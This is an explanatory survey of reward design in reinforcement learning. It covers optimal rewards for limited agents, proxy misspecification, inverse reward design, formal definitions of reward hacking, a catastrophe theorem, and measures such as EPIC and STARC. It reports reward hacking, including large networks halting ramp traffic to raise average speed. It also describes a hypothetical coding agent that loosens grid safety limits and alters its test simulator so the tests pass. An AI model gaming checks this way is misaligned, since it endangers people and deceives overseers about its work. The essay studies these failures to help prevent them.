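Keeping the ranking unchanged rules out rewards that would make a limited agent prefer a policy it can carry out well over one that is better only in theory. Sorg points out that the guarantee for shaping does not depend on the agent. It protects a best policy that the agent may never reach. The Dark Room agent, by contrast, did well because its reward favored the longer route around the dark. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that can change the best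 policy.

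## What goes wrong when such a reward is taken for the designer's goals?

A reward that suits a limited agent can produce very good results for the designer and still differ from what the designer wants. Someone who mistakes the reward for the designer's goals may use it where it no longer works, draw false conclusions about those goals, or give it to an agent that maximizes it too well.

### Reusing a reward under other conditions

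Suppose a designer finds the best Fish-or-Bait reward for 25,000 steps and later uses it for runs of 50,000. The penalty on fish keeps the agent eating worms, which earn the designer at most 0.04 × 50,000 = 2,000. By the break-even estimates, an agent that learned to fish in 12,000 steps and then earned 0.074 per step would earn about 2,800. Extra time doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent learns from its own reward, which penalizes fish.

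The opposite mistake can do even more harm. If the designer uses the reward meant for a run of 26,000 steps in a run of 13,000, the agent spends about 12,000 steps learning to fish and has only 1,000 left to benefit from it. That yields about 74, compared with up to 520 from worms.

A reward can also fail when the available options change. For example, the three options worth 3, 2 and 1 to the designer might have rewards of 3, 1 and 2. The agent chooses the best option while it is available. If that option disappears, the agent takes the one worth 1 instead of the one worth 2. Earlier runs would not have revealed the problem, because the agent chose the best option in all of them.

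A better agent can still choose badly if its reward compensates for a weakness it doesn't have. The agent that was wrongly certain of success needed a reward such as 0.1 for success, 0.2 for the safe act and 0 for failure. Suppose the designer replaces it with an agent that knows the true odds, and the chance of success then rises from 5% to 90%. The risky act is now worth 0.9 to the designer, but the new agent expects only 0.09 from it and 0.2 from the safe act. It therefore chooses the safe act, as it would at any odds. With the designer's own reward, it would have chosen correctly whatever the odds.

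Some rewards transfer, as Sorg's did between the Dark Room and Windy World, where the agent had the same weakness. Before reusing a reward, a designer therefore needs to know which weakness it compensates for and whether the new agent has it.

### More capable agents with the same reward

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested what happens when agents become more capable while a flawed reward stays the same. Pan and colleagues wrote nine *proxy rewards*, which replace the designer's own reward during training, for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in too small an area. They trained neural networks of different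 sizes on each proxy, then scored the networks by the designer's own reward, which they call the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents got less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size because the agent switched to different behavior. In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway kept their speed. This raised the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp could not complete their commutes.

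Whether an agent does well on the insulin task depends on whose goals count as the true reward. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. At those prices the larger networks' treatment cost more overall, though a patient who could afford it might still prefer it.

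Longer training can have the same effect as a larger network. In Riverraid, when the proxy put too little weight on smooth flying, the true reward first rose and then fell as training went on. Pan and colleagues list this proxy among the four harmless ones, apparently because they based that list mainly on network size.

In most of the cases checked, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across runs, both early in training and at the end. The speed proxy was the exception. So a designer who sees the two rise together in early runs can't conclude that they will keep rising together.

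These experiments don't test optimal rewards directly, because Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed proxies and did not search for the best reward for each network. Still, the speed proxy worked reasonably well for small networks but badly for large ones, which illustrates the risk of reusing a reward on a stronger agent. Farquhar and colleagues' box-pushing experiment showed a similar change when only the agent's horizon grew. But greater capability isn't always harmful. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks also scored more points in the game.

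### Inferring the designer's goals from a reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In its example, Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the robot's reward on maps without lava and doesn't think to penalize lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava when it encounters some.

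Their method starts from the assumption that a designer probably chose a reward because it works well in the training environment. Let J_O(R) be the expected designer's return there when the agent has reward R. A designer with true reward R_O then chooses R with probability

P(R | R_O) ∝ exp(β · J_O(R))

The number β sets how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very large β the designer almost always picks the best candidate. Bayes' rule turns this around:

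P(R_O | R) ∝ P(R_O) · exp(β · J_O(R)) / Z(R_O)

Here P(R_O) is how likely each goal seemed beforehand, and Z(R_O) is the sum of exp(β · J_O(R′)) over every reward R′ that the designer could have chosen. Dividing by Z matters because almost any behavior earns a high return under some goals, so R doing well under such a goal is little evidence that the designer has that goal.

On a map without lava, a goal that penalizes lava and a goal that ignores it give every reward the same J_O. Alice's reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot should treat lava's value as unknown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample several possible goals and choose the route with the best worst-case result across them. In their simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. The task became much harder when the software first sorted all terrain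 into dirt, grass or target, because the software could mistake lava for a target.

This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that the designer would welcome, such as a pot of gold. Another limitation is that the method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure.

The formula includes a model of the agent as well as of the designer, because J_O(R) depends on what the agent does with R. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the agent plans almost optimally. They contrast their work with Singh's and Sorg's because it deals with the designer's mistakes rather than the agent's limits. If the agent is limited too, an observer who assumes it plans almost optimally can reach the wrong conclusion about the designer's goals.

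Fish-or-Bait shows how large the error can be. An observer sees a designer choose a reward that favors worms and penalizes fish, for a run of 25,000 steps. Suppose the only alternative was a reward that favors fish. The observer considers two goals equally likely beforehand: the designer's actual one, with 1 for a fish and 0.04 for a worm, and one that values only worms, at 0.04 each. With β = 0.01 and the earlier estimates of the agent's earnings, the result depends heavily on the assumed agent:

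| Assumed agent | Actual designer's return with the worm reward | Actual designer's return with the fish reward | Inferred probability that the designer prefers fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishes well from the first step | 1,000 | 1,850 | 0.02% |
| Needs 12,000 steps to learn to fish | 1,000 | about 960 | 37% |

An observer who assumes the agent is a perfect fisher is almost certain that the designer cares only about worms. An observer who knows the agent takes time to learn is rightly unsure, because the worm reward makes sense under either goal. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise assumes that the agent's policy under each reward is known. Someone who finds a reward in a finished system would have to work out that policy.

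The same difficulty arises when an observer infers goals from behavior. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an observer with a wrong model of the agent is sure to recover the right ranking of policies only if the agent always behaves as the assumed kind of agent would under some reward with that same ranking. The Fish-or-Bait agent does not meet this condition. Even with the designer's own reward, it lives on worms in a run of 25,000 steps, which a perfect agent would do only if its reward favored worms.

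### Mistaking an advantage function for a reward

Designers of language models often learn a reward by showing people pairs of outputs, recording which one each person prefers, and fitting a function to those preferences. For tasks with several steps, the usual method assumes that people prefer the sample of behavior with the higher total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people instead judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available.

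Suppose every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away both total −2, so the usual method predicts that people will have no preference. But the steps away leave the agent four steps further from the goal, and most people would probably prefer the steps towards it. The *optimal advantage* captures this difference:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Q\* is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and V\* is the expected return if it acts optimally from the start. The optimal advantage, Q\* − V\*, is therefore zero for the best action and negative for every other action. In the example, it is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. If people judge by the optimal advantage, the fitted function approximates it, but the people who use that function think it is the reward.

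If the function is exactly right, the mistake does no harm to the agent's behavior, because the best policies stay the same. The function's highest value in every state is zero, so no policy can total more than zero, and a policy reaches zero only by taking a best action at every step. Knox and colleagues point out that the exact optimal advantage is the true reward after shaping with the optimal values as potentials. In the earlier example with events a, b and c, this shaping gave rewards of −9, 0 and 0. An agent with those rewards acts perfectly, but anyone who read them as the designer's values would conclude that the designer dislikes a, which is worth 1, and doesn't care about c, which is worth 10.

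Errors in the fitted function can still do harm. When people compare samples of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward fits their answers equally well, so the data can't determine that constant. Suppose the fitted values in the example are 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it never finishes. If the values are too low, the agent may end a run that the designer wants it to continue.

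Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximize the sum of the fitted values with agents that take the highest-valued action in each state, a choice that doesn't change if a constant is added to every value. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent would do better from whether any loop had a positive total and whether the best policy ends the run. Including samples that continue past the end of a run, where every further step earns zero, also helped. This moved the highest value in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

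A simulated judge that followed the optimal advantage made all the choices in these tests, so the tests can't show that people judge this way. For that, Knox and colleagues rely on their earlier work, which found that the optimal advantage fits human choices better than total reward does.

By their account, the methods used to train ChatGPT and Llama 2 mostly avoid the problem. These methods treat each reply as a separate choice and don't add up scores over a conversation. The model learns to give the reply with the highest score, which is correct whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The difference would matter if someone used the scores to train a model over whole conversations or read them as a measure of what users value.

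### When a reward is both optimal and hackable

A reward may be the best one for a particular agent and still be dangerous to maximize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition of the danger. A proxy reward R is *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_O(π) < J_O(π′) and J_R(π) > J_R(π′)

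J_O is the designer's expected return, and J_R is the expected return under the proxy. The proxy is *unhackable* if it never reverses the designer's preference between two policies, though it may treat them as equal when the designer prefers one.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the designer. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the designer prefers. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. It becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. For example, the robot could clean only the attic, with a probability of 0.9. This policy is worth 0.9 under the proxy and 0.9 to the designer, while cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under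 the proxy and 1 to the designer.

Their main theorem generalizes this. If the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a narrow range, an unhackable proxy must rank all the available policies exactly as the designer's reward does, unless one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. This remains true when considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

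If a proxy ties two policies that the designer ranks differently, mixing policies at random can produce a pair that the two rank in opposite order. Suppose policies A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the designer, and the proxy gives them 3, 1 and 1. With only these three policies, the proxy is unhackable, because it never reverses the designer's ranking of any two. But a policy that follows A a quarter of the time and C otherwise is worth 1.5 under both rewards, so the proxy ranks it above B and the designer ranks it below B. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in what the agent does, there is an unhackable proxy that doesn't just copy the designer's ranking.

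A reward can be optimal for an agent and still be hackable, because hackability depends on every pair of policies in the set, including those the agent will never reach. To find the optimal reward, we compare only the policies the agent follows under each candidate reward. In Fish-or-Bait, the best reward for an agent with 25,000 steps is hackable because it ranks a life of eating worms above a life of eating fish. It is still the best reward because the agent can't learn to fish in that time.

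The designer's own reward is always unhackable, but an agent given that reward can still earn very little, as happened in the hidden-food experiment. So a bounded agent may need a hackable reward to do well.

Whether a reward is hackable also depends on the environment. The reward that suited the wrongly certain agent is unhackable when the risky act succeeds 5% of the time, but hackable when it succeeds 90% of the time.

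Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it misjudges are ones no training run would find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before relying on it.

A weaker definition of reward hacking compares the optimized policy with an existing one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. They count it as reward hacking only if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards aren't hackable in this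 weaker sense. Maximizing a repaired reward therefore won't earn less true reward than the base policy, but the repaired reward may still rank many other policies wrongly.

### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

Hackability means only that a bad pair of policies exists. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to find a catastrophic policy. They study *consequentialist* rewards, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

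Marklund and colleagues call an expected result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. One is the expected result of the best policy that someone could choose with no information about the environment or the designer's goals. A robot with a random neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie still, which is useless but harmless. The other is the expected result when a very capable agent maximizes a reward unrelated to the designer's. Such an agent may rearrange the world in ways that destroy almost everything the designer values.

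They then ask how much information a reward must contain about the designer's goals to keep the agent above a threshold T. Their theorem gives a minimum, in bits:

information ≥ (1/p) · [T · log₂(T/u) + (1 − T) · log₂((1 − T)/(1 − u))]

Here u is the average result of maximizing the best unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The number p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about a chosen outcome, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where that chance is highest. If p is small, the reward has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will be impossible.

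The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment and maximizes the expected reward exactly.
- An outcome's value to the designer is independent of what the agent can bring about.
- The designer's reward for one outcome reveals nothing about the reward for any other.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of power outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The researchers compare this to recent reports of coding agents that modify tests to raise their scores. A designer can correct any one failure after noticing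 it, but there may be too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

The amount of information the theorem requires depends heavily on the values of T, u and p. If T = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a billion, the minimum is then about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is a lot of human feedback but not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that each outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the reward must cover millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own analysis, the relevant quantity is the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, about 7 bits are enough, however long the outcome's full description is. The requirement is therefore prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or p is far below one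 in a billion.

The most doubtful assumption is that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. People who dislike one blackout usually dislike similar ones. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group have the same value and the values of different groups are unrelated. The minimum has the same form, but p now refers to reaching any outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays tiny, but their case is one where all outcomes in a group are possible or impossible together. If a group is broad, such as all outcomes in which the lights stay on, a capable agent could probably reach one of them in almost any environment. With p close to 1, the minimum in the example above falls to about 2.3 bits.

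They also prove that limiting the agent can help. However little information the designer can convey, some reward and some degree of optimization do better than the best uninformed policy, provided that such policies sometimes differ in value. This fits Sorg's results, in which a flawed reward helps a limited agent. But Sorg's designer can score every run by the true reward, and could give that reward to an unbounded agent. Marklund and colleagues assume that nobody can write the true reward down.

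### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

The catastrophe argument depends on the agent maximizing its reward. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training by reward need not produce such an agent, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. A robot that earns reward for putting trash in a bin may simply acquire a tendency to put trash in bins. If it never tampered with its reward signal during training, reward never strengthened a tendency to tamper. A robot that aims to collect trash might even avoid tampering, because further training on a corrupted signal could change that aim.

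Critics reply that when the action that earns the most reward isn't the one that best does the task, a system that predicts its reward and acts on the prediction will outscore one that just does the task, so training should gradually favor the reward-predicting system. How strong this pressure is depends partly on whether the system ever tries actions that earn more reward than doing the task. Some critics accept Turner's main point but don't consider it new, and others doubt that any single claim holds for all forms of reinforcement learning.

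The answer differs between kinds of agent. Sorg's planning agents calculate the reward of possible futures and choose the plan with the highest total, so the reward is their goal. The Fish-or-Bait agent acts on estimates of future reward, and with enough experience it comes close to maximizing that reward. A language model that has finished training usually has no reward to consult when it answers a user. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems, which no longer learn, behave as if they were maximizing something.

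Turner's argument therefore weakens the prediction that a trained system will pursue a flawed reward to an extreme, but it does little to make reuse safer. An agent trained to avoid fish will still avoid them in a longer run whether or not reward is its goal, and the large networks in Pan and colleagues' simulation stopped the cars on the ramp whatever their goals were. The argument also adds a source of error for someone trying to infer goals from a reward, since besides the reward possibly not matching what the designer wants, the trained agent may not pursue it.

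## How can a designer write and check a reward, given all this?

Most designers find a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that 92% of the 24 experienced practitioners it surveyed had written their latest reward this way. In effect, these designers search for the optimal reward by hand, often without separating the reward they train on from the one they use to judge the result.

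### Trial and error

Booth and colleagues studied this habit in a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's thirst experiment, in which a thirsty agent can't eat and the designer counts the steps without hunger. In this version, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, and a run lasts 200 steps. The agent's reward consists of four numbers, for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The designer's own reward is (0, 0, 1, 1), in that order.

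They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the designer's return. Then they changed the agent's discount factor or learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. Each score averaged only ten runs, so noise explains part of this, but the largest differences remained over 1,000 runs. With the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), agents were not hungry for about 94,000 of 400,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.8, and for about 13,000 at 0.99.

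Booth and colleagues call such a reward overfit to its learner. Sorg's optimal reward also fits one particular agent, but the designer intends that fit.

The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5), which is the designer's reward multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Because all runs have the same length, it ranks every history as the designer does. A search over thousands of candidates can therefore end at a reward that keeps the designer's ranking.

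Next, 30 students and researchers with experience of reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for the same task. Every available algorithm could learn from the designer's own reward, yet 97% of participants added hints to it. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well for the designer as the best possible policy. With food and water in neighboring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 passed with food and water in opposite corners. The other 16 rank some worse policy at least as high as the designer's best one. The test covers only the top of the ranking, so it doesn't show how many other policies the rewards misrank.

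The main cause was that participants scored single events and forgot that the agent adds up the scores. In the interviews, 83% described weighing how good each state is. One chose (−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1), which puts being hungry but not thirsty above being fed but thirsty, and the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Another chose (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1), which works only when food and water are close together. In the smaller of the two grids, the walk between them takes three steps in the easiest layout, and the agent completes it without becoming thirsty about 73% of the time. In the hardest layout, the walk takes nine steps and the figure is about 39%, so the agent earns more by staying at the water and collecting 0.5 on most steps.

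Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfit their rewards. Each of the 15 had tried and dropped a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms, by a margin of 20,000 or more steps without hunger out of a million (2%). The researchers did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so the result shows that the final rewards often carried over badly to other learners, but they may still have suited the participants' own.

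### Crashing, idling and arriving

In a small grid, a designer can compute the best policy under a reward. Nobody can do that for a self-driving car, but a designer can still compare a few histories. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications and studies the rewards in ten of them closely. For the nine rewards that allow it, the paper compares the total for a car that drives well and crashes halfway with the total for a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards rank the crash higher.

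Knox and colleagues then worked out how much risk each reward accepts. Let G be the return of a history and p the chance of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(idle) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

If arriving is worth 10, idling 0 and crashing −50, driving and idling have the same expected reward when the probability p of arriving is 5/6, or five safe trips for every crash. If each trip is ten kilometers and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash per 55 km. Requiring 100,000 km between crashes would take a penalty about 10,000 times the reward for arriving.

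A car would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards if it crashed at 2,000 times the rate roughly estimated for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Despite these results, the rewards may have trained the cars well. A car that is still learning to drive may learn never to move if it faces the full penalty for a crash, so a smaller penalty could compensate for its lack of skill. Knox and colleagues recognize this, but point out that the most useful penalty then depends on how well the car currently drives. They suggest setting the true reward to match the level of risk people accept, and starting training with a smaller penalty that is gradually raised to its true size.

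In eight of the ten papers, the published reward included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the center of the lane, but none of the eight said which parts were the goal and which were aids to learning. So a reader can't tell whether a low crash penalty was meant to help learning or was a mistake about the goal. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on how designers arrive at driving rewards.

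### Three measures of agreement

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* extends the crash test to many pairs of histories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

Here P is the number of pairs that the reward and a person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

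In their example, the rewards for arriving, idling and crashing are again 10, 0 and −50. A fourth option arrives 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, so its expected reward is 4. The reward ranks this option above idling, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The designer only needs to rank the options for this, not write a reward of their own.

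A second measure, *EPIC*, compares two written rewards. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, first remove any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen mix of steps:

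distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

This is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive multiple, and 1 for exact opposites. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that if a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the adjustment only subtracts a constant. For two such rewards, ρ is therefore their ordinary correlation.

EPIC ignores how the environment works. *STARC*, from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), takes it into account. It first computes, for each action,

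c(R)(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the expected return from each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then scales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are:

distance = ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

With the usual Euclidean length, this runs from 0 to 2. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike.

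The agent that was wrongly certain of success illustrates the difference. The designer's rewards were 1 for success, 0.2 for the safe act and 0 for failure, and the agent's were 0.1, 0.2 and 0. At a 5% chance of success, the risky act averages 0.05 under the designer's reward and 0.005 under the agent's. After subtracting V, the values of the risky and safe acts are −0.075 and 0.075 for the designer, and −0.0975 and 0.0975 for the agent. These pairs are identical once scaled to the same size, so the STARC distance is 0. At a 90% chance of success, the risky act is better under the designer's reward and the safe act is better under the agent's, so the distance is 2.

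The next table adds an illustrative Fish-or-Bait reward of 0.5 for a worm, −0.5 for a fish and 0 for nothing. The table weights the three events in each example equally. For the coefficient, it compares histories that contain only one kind of event.

| | Perfect agreement | Fish-or-Bait reward | Reward for the wrongly certain agent, 5% success | Same reward, 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment coefficient | 1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
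| EPIC distance | 0 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| STARC distance | 0 | above 0 | 0 | 2 |

These values also depend on which steps or histories the designer compares. If 1% of the steps yield fish, 9% yield worms and the rest yield nothing, the EPIC distance in Fish-or-Bait falls to 0.79. If every history comes from an agent that eats only worms, the coefficient can be a perfect 1, because none of the pairs involves a fish.

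A poor score doesn't show that a reward trains badly, because none of these measures includes the agent's learning time, memory or errors. EPIC and STARC put an upper bound on how much the designer can lose when an agent fully optimizes the wrong reward. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with that loss was 0.856 and EPIC's was 0.778. But a Fish-or-Bait agent with 25,000 steps never gets close to full optimization. Conversely, the designer's own reward always gets a perfect score, even in the hidden-food experiment, where it left the agent stuck.

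STARC distances are also hard to estimate in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance to the reward's exact opposite was 1.71, so the estimates still correctly ranked the shaped copy as closer.

In ordinary cases, a reward that agrees more with the designer's ranking often trains agents better. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the hunger and thirst task. They picked the one that trained better 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when given the coefficient. The comparison averaged three learning algorithms over many settings, so the result didn't depend on one algorithm. But the study's expert ranking came from the same rule that judged the trained agents, and real experts' rankings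 may be less accurate.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs with rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient, and in 20% with rewards from the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Setting the weights was slow for both groups, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

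### Searching for a reward automatically

To find the best reward for a limited agent, a designer has to search by what the agent earns. Sorg's brute-force search in Fish-or-Bait had to set only three numbers, and the count of candidates multiplies with every number added. His faster method, *policy gradient for reward design*, adjusts the reward during a single run. It applies to agents that plan with a model. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as food eaten or the novelty of an action, and the method tunes the weights β. Each step goes as follows:

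1. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and gives each action a a score Q(a), the discounted reward it expects. It also computes how much each score would change with each weight. For a weighted sum, this is the discounted amount of each feature along the planned route.
2. It picks an action at random, with probability proportional to e^(τQ(a)), so higher scores make an action more likely. The number τ sets how strongly.
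3. It subtracts the average feature amounts over all actions, weighted by their probabilities, from those of the chosen action. The difference shows which weights would have made this choice more likely. The agent multiplies it by τ and adds it to a running record z, in which older entries fade.
4. It receives the designer's reward r and updates the weights: β ← β + α(r · z − λβ). Here α is the step size, and the λβ term stops the weights from growing without limit.

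Suppose two actions are equally likely. The plan after the first collects two units of novelty and no food, and the plan after the second collects one unit of food and no novelty. If the agent picks the first, the difference from the average is +1 for novelty and −0.5 for food. If z was empty and the designer's reward is then 1, with τ = 1, α = 0.1 and λ = 0, the weight on novelty rises by 0.1 and the weight on food falls by 0.05. A single update can be misleading, but over many steps the weights drift towards values that earn more of the designer's reward, whether or not those values rank outcomes as the designer does.

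Sorg reports that this method produced better agents than the designer's reward did in several environments. The extra computation per step is proportional to the computation used for planning. But the method requires the designer's reward throughout the run, and like any method that improves weights through small changes, it can stop at weights that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

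Many recent methods use language models to propose rewards. In RF-Agent, a language model searches a tree of candidate rewards, and REvolve evolves rewards using human feedback. *ROOT* (2026), on rewards for user-specified behavior, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cite both methods. *ROOT* also cites R\*, which evolves a reward's structure and tunes its parameters, and ORSO, which selects among rewards while the agent trains. Muslimani and colleagues left such tools out of their spacecraft study because most need too much training to give a person quick feedback. A search that scores rewards by training one agent can also overfit to that agent, whether or not a language model proposes the candidates.

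Muslimani and colleagues also automate the search, but for agreement with a person. For each pair of histories, let y be 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. Their method, Soft-TAC, adjusts the reward to maximize the average of

y · tanh(α · [G(first) − G(second)])

If the person makes no errors, α is very large, and the search set contains a reward that agrees with every comparison, then the best solutions are exactly the rewards that do so. Soft-TAC would therefore reject the Fish-or-Bait reward once the data included a fish run and a worm run. Soft-TAC is for recovering the designer's reward, whereas Sorg's method is for finding the best reward for the agent.

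### Practical rules and their costs

A designer should write the judging reward first and keep it separate from the training reward. The crash test and the alignment coefficient apply to the judging reward, because only that reward has to match people's preferences. To test a training reward, the designer should train an agent on it and score the agent on fresh runs with the judging reward. This means maintaining a second function and computing a second score for every run. If the designer can't write the judging reward down, people have to rank the results.

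The designer should also record the conditions for which they chose the training reward, including the learning algorithm and its settings, what the agent can observe, how far ahead it plans, the environment and the number of steps. Noting which weakness the reward compensates for would help anyone who wants to reuse it. This takes little effort, but only one of the ten papers on autonomous driving that Knox and colleagues studied fully described even the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step.

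When any of these conditions changes, the designer should choose the reward again. This can take a lot of computation, and Booth and colleagues' search took about 21 billion steps for each setting of the learner. As a quicker first check, the designer can run the new agent on the old reward, the designer's own reward, and a few runners-up from the last search.

Some changes in the environment are hard to notice. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments in which a reward fails. One that it found was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward led the car to crash. Some of these environments were easy by simple measures of difficulty. For cases that no search has covered, the agent can treat its reward as uncertain evidence about the goal, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose.

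If an order-preserving reward does as well as one with a reversal, the designer should use it, because it is less likely to mislead a better agent later. The first candidate is the designer's own reward, which in one of Booth and colleagues' comparisons was the best of 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms. The next candidates are adding a constant when all runs have the same length, potential-based shaping, and changing the gaps between rewards, though changing the gaps can still reverse the ranking of histories.

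Trying these first means training more candidates and sometimes getting a lower return. Without a reversal, the wrongly certain agent would lose 0.15 per choice, three-quarters of what it could earn, so the reversal is worth having. In Fish-or-Bait at 25,000 steps, the gain from penalizing fish was small and may partly be due to luck. A designer who expects to run the agent for longer later could reasonably give up that gain.
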